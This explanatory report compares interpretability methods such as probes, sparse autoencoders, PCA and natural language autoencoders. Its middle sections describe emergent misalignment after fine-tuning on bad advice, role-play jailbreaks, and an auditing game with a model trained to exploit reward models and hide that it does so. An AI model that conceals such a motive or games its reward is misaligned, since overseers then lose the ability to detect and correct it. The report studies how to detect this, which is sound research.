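Steering tests whether a direction pushes the output towards a topic or behaviour. A more demanding test is whether the direction controls one specific variable in a calculation. Swapping Texas for California in the question about Dallas was a test of this kind. *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller et al., 2025) standardises such tests so that methods can be compared.

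Researchers first write down the variables that they think a model uses for a task, such as whether to carry the one in an addition. A method then has to find where the model represents one of these variables. The benchmark tests the method's answer by copying that part of the activation from one prompt into another and checking whether the output changes as the researchers' hypothesis predicts.

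Distributed alignment search (DAS) consistently did best, as expected, because it was the only method that trained its directions to make these swaps work. Neurons (here, the individual numbers in the activation), principal components and SAE features can be compared more fairly, because all three used the same supervised procedure to choose the units to swap. Principal components and SAE features generally did no better than neurons. SAE features did worst of the three on most tasks, with the exception of a multiple-choice task on which PCA did very badly.

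The individual numbers in an activation need not mean anything by themselves, so failing to beat them is a poor result for a dictionary of interpretable features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had found a similar weakness using GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The SAE features were interpretable but controlled the answer less well than directions computed from labelled prompts. One reason was that when two concepts mattered for the task, the SAE tended to learn only the one that contributed slightly more to the activation.

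Methods that aren't limited to single directions have since done better. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions during training in a competition based on the benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes an unsupervised method that divides activation space into regions, each with its own few directions. This method beat SAEs by up to 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice task and was often better at steering.

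These results fit Braun's explanation that one direction is too simple for some behaviours. But success with a more flexible method is harder to interpret, because a nonlinear method trained on the task may learn to do part of the calculation itself instead of finding it in the model. Probes with a hidden layer can have the same problem.

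## Which methods reveal something nobody was looking for?

SAEs have done better at discovery than at detection or steering. Researchers have used their features to uncover mistakes in datasets and to propose an explanation for a surprising kind of misbehaviour. PCA has also revealed an unexpected direction, after researchers averaged out most of the variation they did not care about. Natural language autoencoders, a newer method that describes activations in words, have done better than SAEs at uncovering a model's hidden motive, but many details in their descriptions are false. In several of these cases a simpler method could have found the same thing, although researchers usually tried it only after they knew what to look for.

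### Why a probe can answer only the question its labels ask

A logistic probe trained on finance labels returns only a finance direction. If the activations also carry information about whether the writer is lying, the probe won't reveal it unless lying predicts the finance label. To find that information with a probe, somebody would first have to suspect it was there and label examples of lying. An SAE's dictionary contains thousands or millions of candidate features that nobody chose in advance.

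Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this difference explains why results on SAEs look contradictory. In the large negative studies of detection and steering, the researcher specifies the concept before starting, whereas in the positive studies the SAE is used to find it. A familiar concept can still be "unknown" in their sense. For example, someone studying news headlines knows what surprise is, but may not know that it predicts how many people click.

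Their main evidence is an earlier experiment on headlines and other texts, led by Movva. The researchers trained an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole text, and selected the features that best predicted how much engagement a headline received. A language model then described each feature, and the researchers treated each description as a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The experiment needed labels for the outcome but not for the concepts. This procedure produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models, prompting a language model or selecting directly from the embeddings, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

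Peng and colleagues also argue that an unreliable feature does less harm in discovery than in detection. Suppose a feature for protests is active on only half of the headlines about protests. It would miss the other half if used as a detector, but for discovery it only has to be active often enough for a researcher to notice its link with engagement and recognise the concept. A language model can then label whether each headline is about protests, and the researcher can use those labels instead of the feature to test whether protests are linked with engagement.

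That check catches false discoveries but not missed ones. If the dictionary has no feature for the concept that matters, the researcher gets no warning, and even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had large gaps. The distinction between known and unknown concepts also doesn't show that SAEs are the best way to find unknown ones. Of the two main examples in *Position*, the headline experiment compared methods, but the circuit work that revealed rhyme planning did not test a simpler method.

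SAE features have turned up facts that few people would have thought to test. Peng and colleagues describe a study of the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, which found that raters often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject ones that emphasised environmental sustainability. *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) finds the themes of a text collection by counting active features instead of words. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, the word-based method found religion and two broad poetic themes, while the feature-based version found religion, race, and historical and civic ideas. Across eight datasets, a language model judge consistently preferred the feature-based themes. The comparison leaves out the strongest competitor, methods that ask a language model to name the themes, which Zheng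 and colleagues say perform well but cost a lot.

### Flaws in datasets

Looking for the features that differ most between two groups of texts can also reveal unintended differences between the groups. Smith and colleagues did this with an early version of the data for their harmful-intent probes. One of the features that best separated harmless from harmful requests responded to question marks. Some harmless requests were questions, but every harmful request was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team doubted they would have noticed this with linear probes alone unless they had read through the data, but they thought other methods might also have revealed it. They also point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one being probed, because the flaw is in the data.

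Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A single feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary logistic probe for the same task over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it was also most active on punctuation.

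The researchers also found wrong labels in CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it differed from the labels were ungrammatical but labelled as grammatical. The researchers made the same discovery by reading the sentences where logistic regression differed from the labels. They then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote differed from 25 per cent of the labels. When CoLA's creators had native speakers do the same, the figure was 13 per cent, so some of the 25 per cent are probably the language models' mistakes.

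Kantamneni and colleagues fitted several detectors to the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. On the sentences that CoLA had apparently mislabelled, however, the single feature did better than a probe on 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A dense probe can learn the pattern behind systematic labelling errors. The sparse autoencoder learned its feature without labels, and the labels were used only to select the feature and set its threshold.

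However, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a lead of 30 percentage points on the mislabelled sentences implies a deficit of about 10 points on the rest. The feature is therefore good for finding suspicious labels but no better than the probe at judging grammar.

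Logistic regression found two of the three flaws, but the SAE had found both first. The probe's output contained evidence of these flaws, but someone who didn't already know about them might not have noticed it. A probe also combines everything that predicts the label into one direction. If harmless requests differ from harmful ones in both question marks and closing brackets, an SAE can list the two differences separately.

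Reading only the features' labels can still mislead. The best feature for a task about places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". The best feature for headlines from Barack Obama's presidency responded to strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation, and its label does not explain why it scored 0.782.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

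In 2025, Betley and others found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by fine-tuning copies of GPT-4o on bad advice. They trained each copy on 6,000 questions with incorrect answers from a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. One copy trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

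To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared it before and after fine-tuning, using an SAE with 2.1 million features:

1. Run both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour, and record the average strength of every feature.
2. Rank the features by how much their strength increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the ten that produce the most misaligned answers while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.
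4. Read the texts on which those ten features are most active.

The most effective feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by asking it to play a role. The researchers called it the toxic persona feature. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. These features suggested an explanation that nobody would get from the description "insecure code": the model has learned from its training text to imitate many characters, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, who also do other harmful things.

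The toxic persona feature increased more in every misaligned model than in any of the other models tested. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the models scored zero on the misalignment test. They began to fail the test only when the share of bad data reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Researchers did not need an SAE to find a direction that controls misalignment. Wang and colleagues describe work by Soligo and others, who computed the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this difference made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made misaligned models behave better. However, the method doesn't provide a description of the direction or break it down into kinds of character. When OpenAI trained reasoning models to give bad answers, the explanation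 also sometimes appeared in their written reasoning, which mentioned a "bad boy persona".

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was also an easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour and had prompts that produced it. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person reading those 100 descriptions might well have become suspicious, but they could not have used steering to narrow the list without a known behaviour to test for.

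Earlier findings can also influence which features later studies select. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features in the same way, keeps the 200 with the largest increases for each field, and then selects by hand. Following earlier work, it gives priority to features whose descriptions mention uncensored personas, deception or a mocking tone. Finding such features again is therefore weak evidence that they matter most.

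### The Assistant Axis

PCA also revealed something about the characters that chat models can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wanted to map these characters and find where the models' usual helpful character, the Assistant, lies among them. They used three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters and a list of 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". For each role, they wrote five instructions to play it and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role. They discarded responses that did not fit the role and separated those in which the model played it fully from those in which it did so only partly, so some roles had two groups. Then they averaged the activations within each group and ran PCA on the averages.

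Averaging the activations for each role makes the components readable. We can think of the activation for one response as the sum of a part that depends on the question, a part that depends on the role, and a part for everything else, such as the wording. PCA on single responses would mix all three. Because every role answers the same questions, the question part has nearly the same average for every role, and PCA removes it by subtracting the overall mean. Averaging over many responses also shrinks the third part, as it did in the finance example, so most of the remaining variation comes from the roles. The cancellation isn't perfect, since some averages include as few as ten responses.

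Roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end of the first component, and professional roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The researchers then measured where the models' ordinary responses, which they had not used to compute the components, fell along it. These responses were almost at the professional end, but near the middle of the other leading components. The first component therefore seems to track how close a model is to its usual character, a property that nobody had used to label the roles.

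The later components were less clear, as expected when each must be orthogonal to the ones before it. The roles' positions on the first component correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. By the third, Gemma had almost nothing in common with the others, and the researchers put question marks after their descriptions.

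This result may depend partly on the list of roles. PCA can find only differences among the roles listed, and a difference accounts for less variance when few roles fall on one side of it. If the list had included only a few fantastical roles, the first component might have captured a different distinction. The agreement between models doesn't rule this out, because all three received the same list, which the researchers had developed with Claude.

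Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second list, of 240 character traits, and the result is somewhat reassuring. The first component ran from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter" to "methodical" and "calm", which again looks like distance from the Assistant. They still suspect their data miss some dimensions of character.

Once they knew what to look for, the researchers switched to a difference in means, subtracting the average role from the model's ordinary average. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at each model's middle layer. They recommend this method for other models, where the first component might represent something else. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to claim a human life story or a new name, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

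They also used the direction to limit how far a model drifts. At each token, if the reading along the direction falls below a threshold, they add enough of the direction to raise it to the threshold. On prompts that use role-play to get harmful answers, this reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of ability. They chose the layers and threshold using these same measures, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

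The direction also revealed that, in simulated conversations, models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing but drifted away when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Drift made harmful answers more likely but did not determine them. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but only "demon" led to many harmful answers.

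### Can an auditor find a hidden motive?

A fairer test of discovery is to hide something in a model and see who can find it. Marks and others built such an auditing game in 2025 around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), they first trained the model on invented documents about 52 preferences of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Reward models supposedly liked chocolate in recipes, for example, and disliked advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. An auditor has to discover the motive that connects the odd behaviours.

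Some human teams in the original game used SAEs to identify the problem and trace it to the training data, but it is unclear how much the SAEs helped beyond searching the data. In a later version, AI agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated form of semantic search, which finds texts by meaning instead of exact words.

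Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor and several combinations of tools. When the auditor could search only the first-stage training data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. No interpretability tool improved on that. The auditor did worse with access to all the training data, because it spent most of its time searching the later stages. A simple search can therefore beat every method in this report, provided the auditor has the data, the data contain the answer, and the auditor searches the right part of them.

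### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic designed their own tool for cases where such a search is impossible. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE, except that it compresses each activation into a short text instead of a few active features. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

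loss = ‖h − R(text)‖²,

where h is the activation, scaled to length 1, and R(text) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to small errors more likely.

This loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments some verbalizers ended up writing gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point. The reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after training on the summaries, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training.

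The most convincing discovery concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before the user had written anything that suggested it. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. It is hard to think of a label for a probe that would have suggested the same idea to them.

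Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in the auditing game, auditors without access to training data found the hidden motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA and the SAE were both trained on general text that did not include the invented documents.

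The comparison somewhat favours the NLA because its verbalizer began as a copy of the model under audit, which had trained on the invented documents. Some descriptions may therefore draw on the copy's memory of those documents rather than on the activation, though this may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the secret. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits but not reward models. Even with the best tools, the auditor failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

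### Plausible but false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details, such as quotations that do not appear in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a historical work that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are correct more often than specific details, and that a claim is more trustworthy if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They could check only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is doing with the text may be wrong just as often, but they cannot be checked by reading it.

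A good reconstruction does not solve this problem, because its score measures the whole description at once. If a description reads "the text is about Texas, and the model wants to please the user", and "Texas" is enough to rebuild most of the activation, the claim about pleasing the user could be false with hardly any effect on the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes that users nevertheless treat reconstruction as their main criterion. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones increased the error more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify the false claims in any one description.

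*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with the interventions that researchers use to check attribution graphs. NLAs allow a similar test. For the rhyme about the starving rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words. They rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference to the model's own activation. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the claim that the model had planned its rhyme, but researchers would have to repeat the test for every claim that matters.

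Later results differ on whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that the rate grows in open models, but grows less when the reconstructor predicts the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims with extensions that include activations from several layers and tokens. They also found that every auditing skill they measured improved early in training, but some got worse with further training.

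The compute NLAs need also limits their use. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took 16 H100 processors a day and a half, and the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Describing every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, whereas a probe or an SAE can process far longer texts. In one audit, the researchers therefore used the NLA only to get a hypothesis. Claude Opus 4.6 had reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, after a rigged calculator returned 492. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph then showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the question.

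## Do the features belong to the model or to the method that found them?

Some features recur across separate training runs, and these probably reflect something in the model. Many others depend on the dictionary's size, its random starting values or the training method, and the usual scores don't show which features are which kind. Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, so researchers measure how well it rebuilds activations, how easy its features are to describe, and how useful they are for detection and editing. A dictionary could do well on all of these measures without containing the directions that the model uses.

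### Recovering known concepts from artificial data

Researchers can work around the missing list by building artificial activations from directions they choose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs on the activations, giving each the correct number of features and average number active.

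When all the concepts were equally common, the TopK design recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. (BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of activations instead of the K largest for each activation.) Only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK feature.

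In a more realistic version, a few concepts were common and most were rare. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the concepts they recovered were the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

This task may be harder than the real one in one respect, because it has only 100 dimensions and real models have thousands. With 20 random directions active at strength 1 in 100 dimensions, interference gives the reading for an absent concept a standard deviation of about 0.45. About 40 absent concepts would then have readings of 1 or more, as high as a typical concept that is present, so a simple encoder would struggle to pick out the right 20. But TopK's success in the first version shows that the directions were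 learnable. Real concepts are also correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

### What random dictionaries can do

The same researchers used real activations to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts stay at or near their random starting values. If the usual scores measure how much a dictionary has learned about the model, the ordinary SAEs should score much better. The table gives two of these scores for Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction for JumpReLU SAEs and editing for BatchTopK SAEs.

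| Version | What stays random | What training can change | Variance explained | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | Everything | 0.85 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Writing directions, approximately | The encoder, and each writing direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Frozen decoder | Writing directions | The encoder, which decides when each feature is active | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
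| Frozen encoder | Reading directions | Activation thresholds and writing directions | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The causal editing test copies feature strengths from one token to another, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues report that the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Most of these near-matches come from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a great deal. A writing direction that has moved as far as allowed is 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times any direction orthogonal to it. If training makes the second part point along a concept, the feature has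 a cosine of about 0.6 with that concept, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues chose this decoder because they had noticed that writing directions in ordinary SAEs also stay near their starting values.

The two fully frozen versions are better tests of what chance alone can do, and they did much worse at reconstruction and editing. But in sparse probing, which here used only the best feature for each concept, the frozen decoder scored 0.70 in one setting, the same as the fully trained SAE. The dictionary has 73,728 features, so some of them are likely to correlate with almost any concept. Sparse probing with one feature is therefore a poor test of whether a dictionary has learned the model's concepts. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, and that their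 work is "not a verdict against SAEs". They did not test transcoders.

A statistical test can screen out features that correlate with a label only by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 most active features of an SAE for Pythia 70M and made an artificial copy of each, with the same correlations among features but no link to the label. Enkhbayar then trained a logistic regression on the features and copies together to predict the sentiment of film reviews, and selected the 129 features whose weights exceeded those of their copies by enough to keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10 per cent. The other 383 aren't necessarily noise, since they may track something other than sentiment. The test also can't show that the model uses the 129 selected features.

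### SAEs trained on models that have learned nothing

A model with random weights has learned no concepts, yet an SAE trained on it can still produce features that are easy to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the entries of each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on the randomized models. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which tokens activate them.

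The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, but the random versions scored lower for the smallest. Scores fell almost to the level of guessing when the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word had a different starting vector each time it appeared.

SAEs may find interpretable features in a random transformer because it still gives a word the same starting vector each time and carries some trace of it through the layers, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. Features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in the trained models, but stayed tied to one token or a few in the random ones. A high interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, but Heap and colleagues don't show that all features are this simple. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which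 is active across several languages and on photographs, would be hard to explain this way.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If features belong to the model, training the same SAE twice on the same data should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They used an algorithm to pair the features of two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

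By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia 160M shared 42 per cent of them, and two with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these were easy to describe, including one for definite articles and similar words in legal language, so a single run misses features that a person would find meaningful. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

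A larger experiment suggests that the inconsistent features matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Because the stable features were active more than twice as often, the researchers switched off four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned parts of words in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for stable features.

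The unstable features may also be different descriptions of the same structure. In some models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, and two SAE runs could cover that circle equally well with different features. Consistent with this, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs spanned similar subspaces. However, these subspaces have an effective size of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, so even unrelated ones would overlap considerably.

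Gerasimov and colleagues addressed part of the problem by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The method requires several training runs instead of one.

### Does a larger dictionary get closer to the truth?

Changing the size of a dictionary changes its features too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, added individual features from larger SAEs to smaller ones. Some features reduced the reconstruction error because they captured information that the smaller SAE had missed, which shows that the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. Others increased the error because they duplicated information already there.

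Features in the larger dictionaries often combined several simpler ones. The researchers found this by training a second SAE on the writing directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein, for example, into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations because they reduce the number of active features. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an SAE can describe every coloured shape using six features with two active at a time, or nine combined features, such as "blue square", with one active at a time. Leask and colleagues conclude that there may be no correct dictionary size, and recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task.

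Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reply most directly to these results. They assume that a model builds each of its vectors from at most K of a large, fixed set of directions, which they call atoms. They prove that if every combination of K atoms occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary of directions can describe all the vectors exactly using fewer than K directions per vector. Any exact dictionary with fewer directions than there are atoms must use at least 2K of them on some text.

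This seems to contradict the coloured-shapes example, where nine combined features reduce K from two to one, but the two cases differ in how the feature strengths vary. A single direction covers every blue square if blue and square always appear equally strongly. But if square can be at strength 1, 2 or 3.5 while blue is at 1, each ratio needs its own direction, and no finite number of combined features is enough. Which account fits a real model better depends on how independently its concepts vary and how much SAE error is acceptable.

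A second theorem predicts that a dictionary too small to hold every atom will recover the most common atoms first, provided that training gets close to the lowest possible error. An atom is guaranteed to be recovered only if it is common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit combined. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, a dictionary of 10,000 features is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 100 atoms. Training may also fail to get close to the lowest possible error. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the true directions could rebuild every activation exactly, but the SAEs left about 29 per cent of the variance unexplained.

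The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features:

- **Features of small dictionaries should survive in larger ones.** About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger sizes.
- **Dictionaries trained on different data should share features.** Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched. For PCA the figure was at most 15 per cent, with a median of 1 per cent.
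- **Large dictionaries should contain both general and specific features.** Features for places, species and the first letters of words were on average most accurate in the two largest dictionaries.

The third prediction could explain feature splitting. Suppose a model has atoms for pets, dogs and cats. With room for one feature, an SAE learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, the general feature can return. A feature for words beginning with "a" followed this pattern, becoming less accurate in medium-sized dictionaries and more accurate again in the largest. Letting the smaller dictionaries use more active features removed the dip, so some splitting may come from demanding too much sparsity.

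These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the common features can persist while each larger dictionary adds many rarer ones that differ between runs. But Peng and colleagues tested only two embedding models, which summarise a whole text in one vector, and they name the residual stream as a next step. At the largest dictionary size, about 11,000 features of one embedding model had close counterparts in the other, so features that persist in the residual stream may also belong more to language than to a particular model.

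### How a few large activations distort the scores

Reconstruction scores and lists of important features can be misleading because models produce enormous activations on a few tokens, which can make the first principal component account for nearly all the variance. In the middle layers of the ten models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, that component's share ranged from 70 to 99.9 per cent.

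When the first principal component accounts for most of the variance, an SAE can score well on variance explained while reconstructing the other components poorly. In the most extreme case, SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

The same component makes the most important features look unreliable. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild the activation (10, 0), where the first number is the reading on the first component. It can use one feature with the direction (1, 0) at strength 10, or two features with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.3, because their second numbers cancel. TopK doesn't penalise strength, so nothing favours the first solution, and different runs find different sets of features. Switching off one of the pair leaves (5, −6.7) or (5, 6.7). This adds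 a large error to the second number, which had been correct, so the feature appears to be very important to the model.

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when switched off had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This problem affects only the very top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, more important features are slightly more likely to recur, which is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more.

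The researchers address this by removing the first component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK also worked in GPT-2, because the penalty is larger for the pair of features (16.7 in the example above) than for the single feature (10). Neither remedy eliminates the general inconsistency between runs. With the first component removed, still only 44 to 68 per cent of all features recurred.

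### ICA as a second opinion

Every SAE looks for directions that allow sparse reconstruction, so agreement with a method that looks for something else would suggest that the features belong to the model. Independent component analysis (ICA) is one such method. It first rescales the activations so that their variance is the same in every direction, which removes the information PCA relies on. It then rotates the axes until the activations' values along them are as far from Gaussian (bell-shaped) as possible.

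We can expect to find concepts in non-Gaussian directions because most concepts are rare. Excess kurtosis, one measure of non-Gaussianity, is zero for a bell curve and large when a reading is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A reading that is 1 on 1 per cent of tokens and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95. A concept with that reading would contribute very little variance, so PCA would probably rank it low.

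Liu and Han ran ICA on one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 2B. Each of the original Gemma Scope SAEs needed thousands of times as many. Standard ICA software did not converge for 10 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Liu and Han reduced the failures to two by scaling every activation to length 1, which limits the effect of very large activations, and by accepting a result once 95 per cent of the directions had converged.

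Annotators could describe 142 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components and were highly confident about 127. A second annotator wrote new prompts to test those 127 descriptions, fully supported 121 and rejected none. In sparse probing, ICA did about as well as public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. Liu and Han also used targeted probe perturbation, which removes the components most related to one class of text and checks whether a probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes do not. ICA beat the public SAEs on this test when a small or moderate number of components were removed.

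Many ICA directions resembled SAE features, although the two methods optimise different things. This is some evidence that those directions are a property of the activations. It doesn't show that the model learned them, since both methods could also find directions for single words in a random model. ICA's least Gaussian components tended to depend on only a few preceding tokens, so it may be biased towards narrow patterns that are easy to describe. It also can't return more directions than the activations have dimensions, and Liu and Han present it as a low-compute first step before training an SAE.

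### The case for going back to neurons

Neurons avoid some of these problems because they are part of the model, so nobody has to train a dictionary to find them. Researchers mostly gave up on them because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's October 2026 essay for Goodfire, argues that this explanation was mostly wrong.

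In a well-known early circuit from an image model, a car detector seemed to spread its information over several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped discover the circuit, now points out that no later neuron uses the combination, so there is no reason to think the model was storing a car there. When Cammarata retrained the same model with later improvements to its architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none originally. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, but not to mixtures of unrelated concepts.

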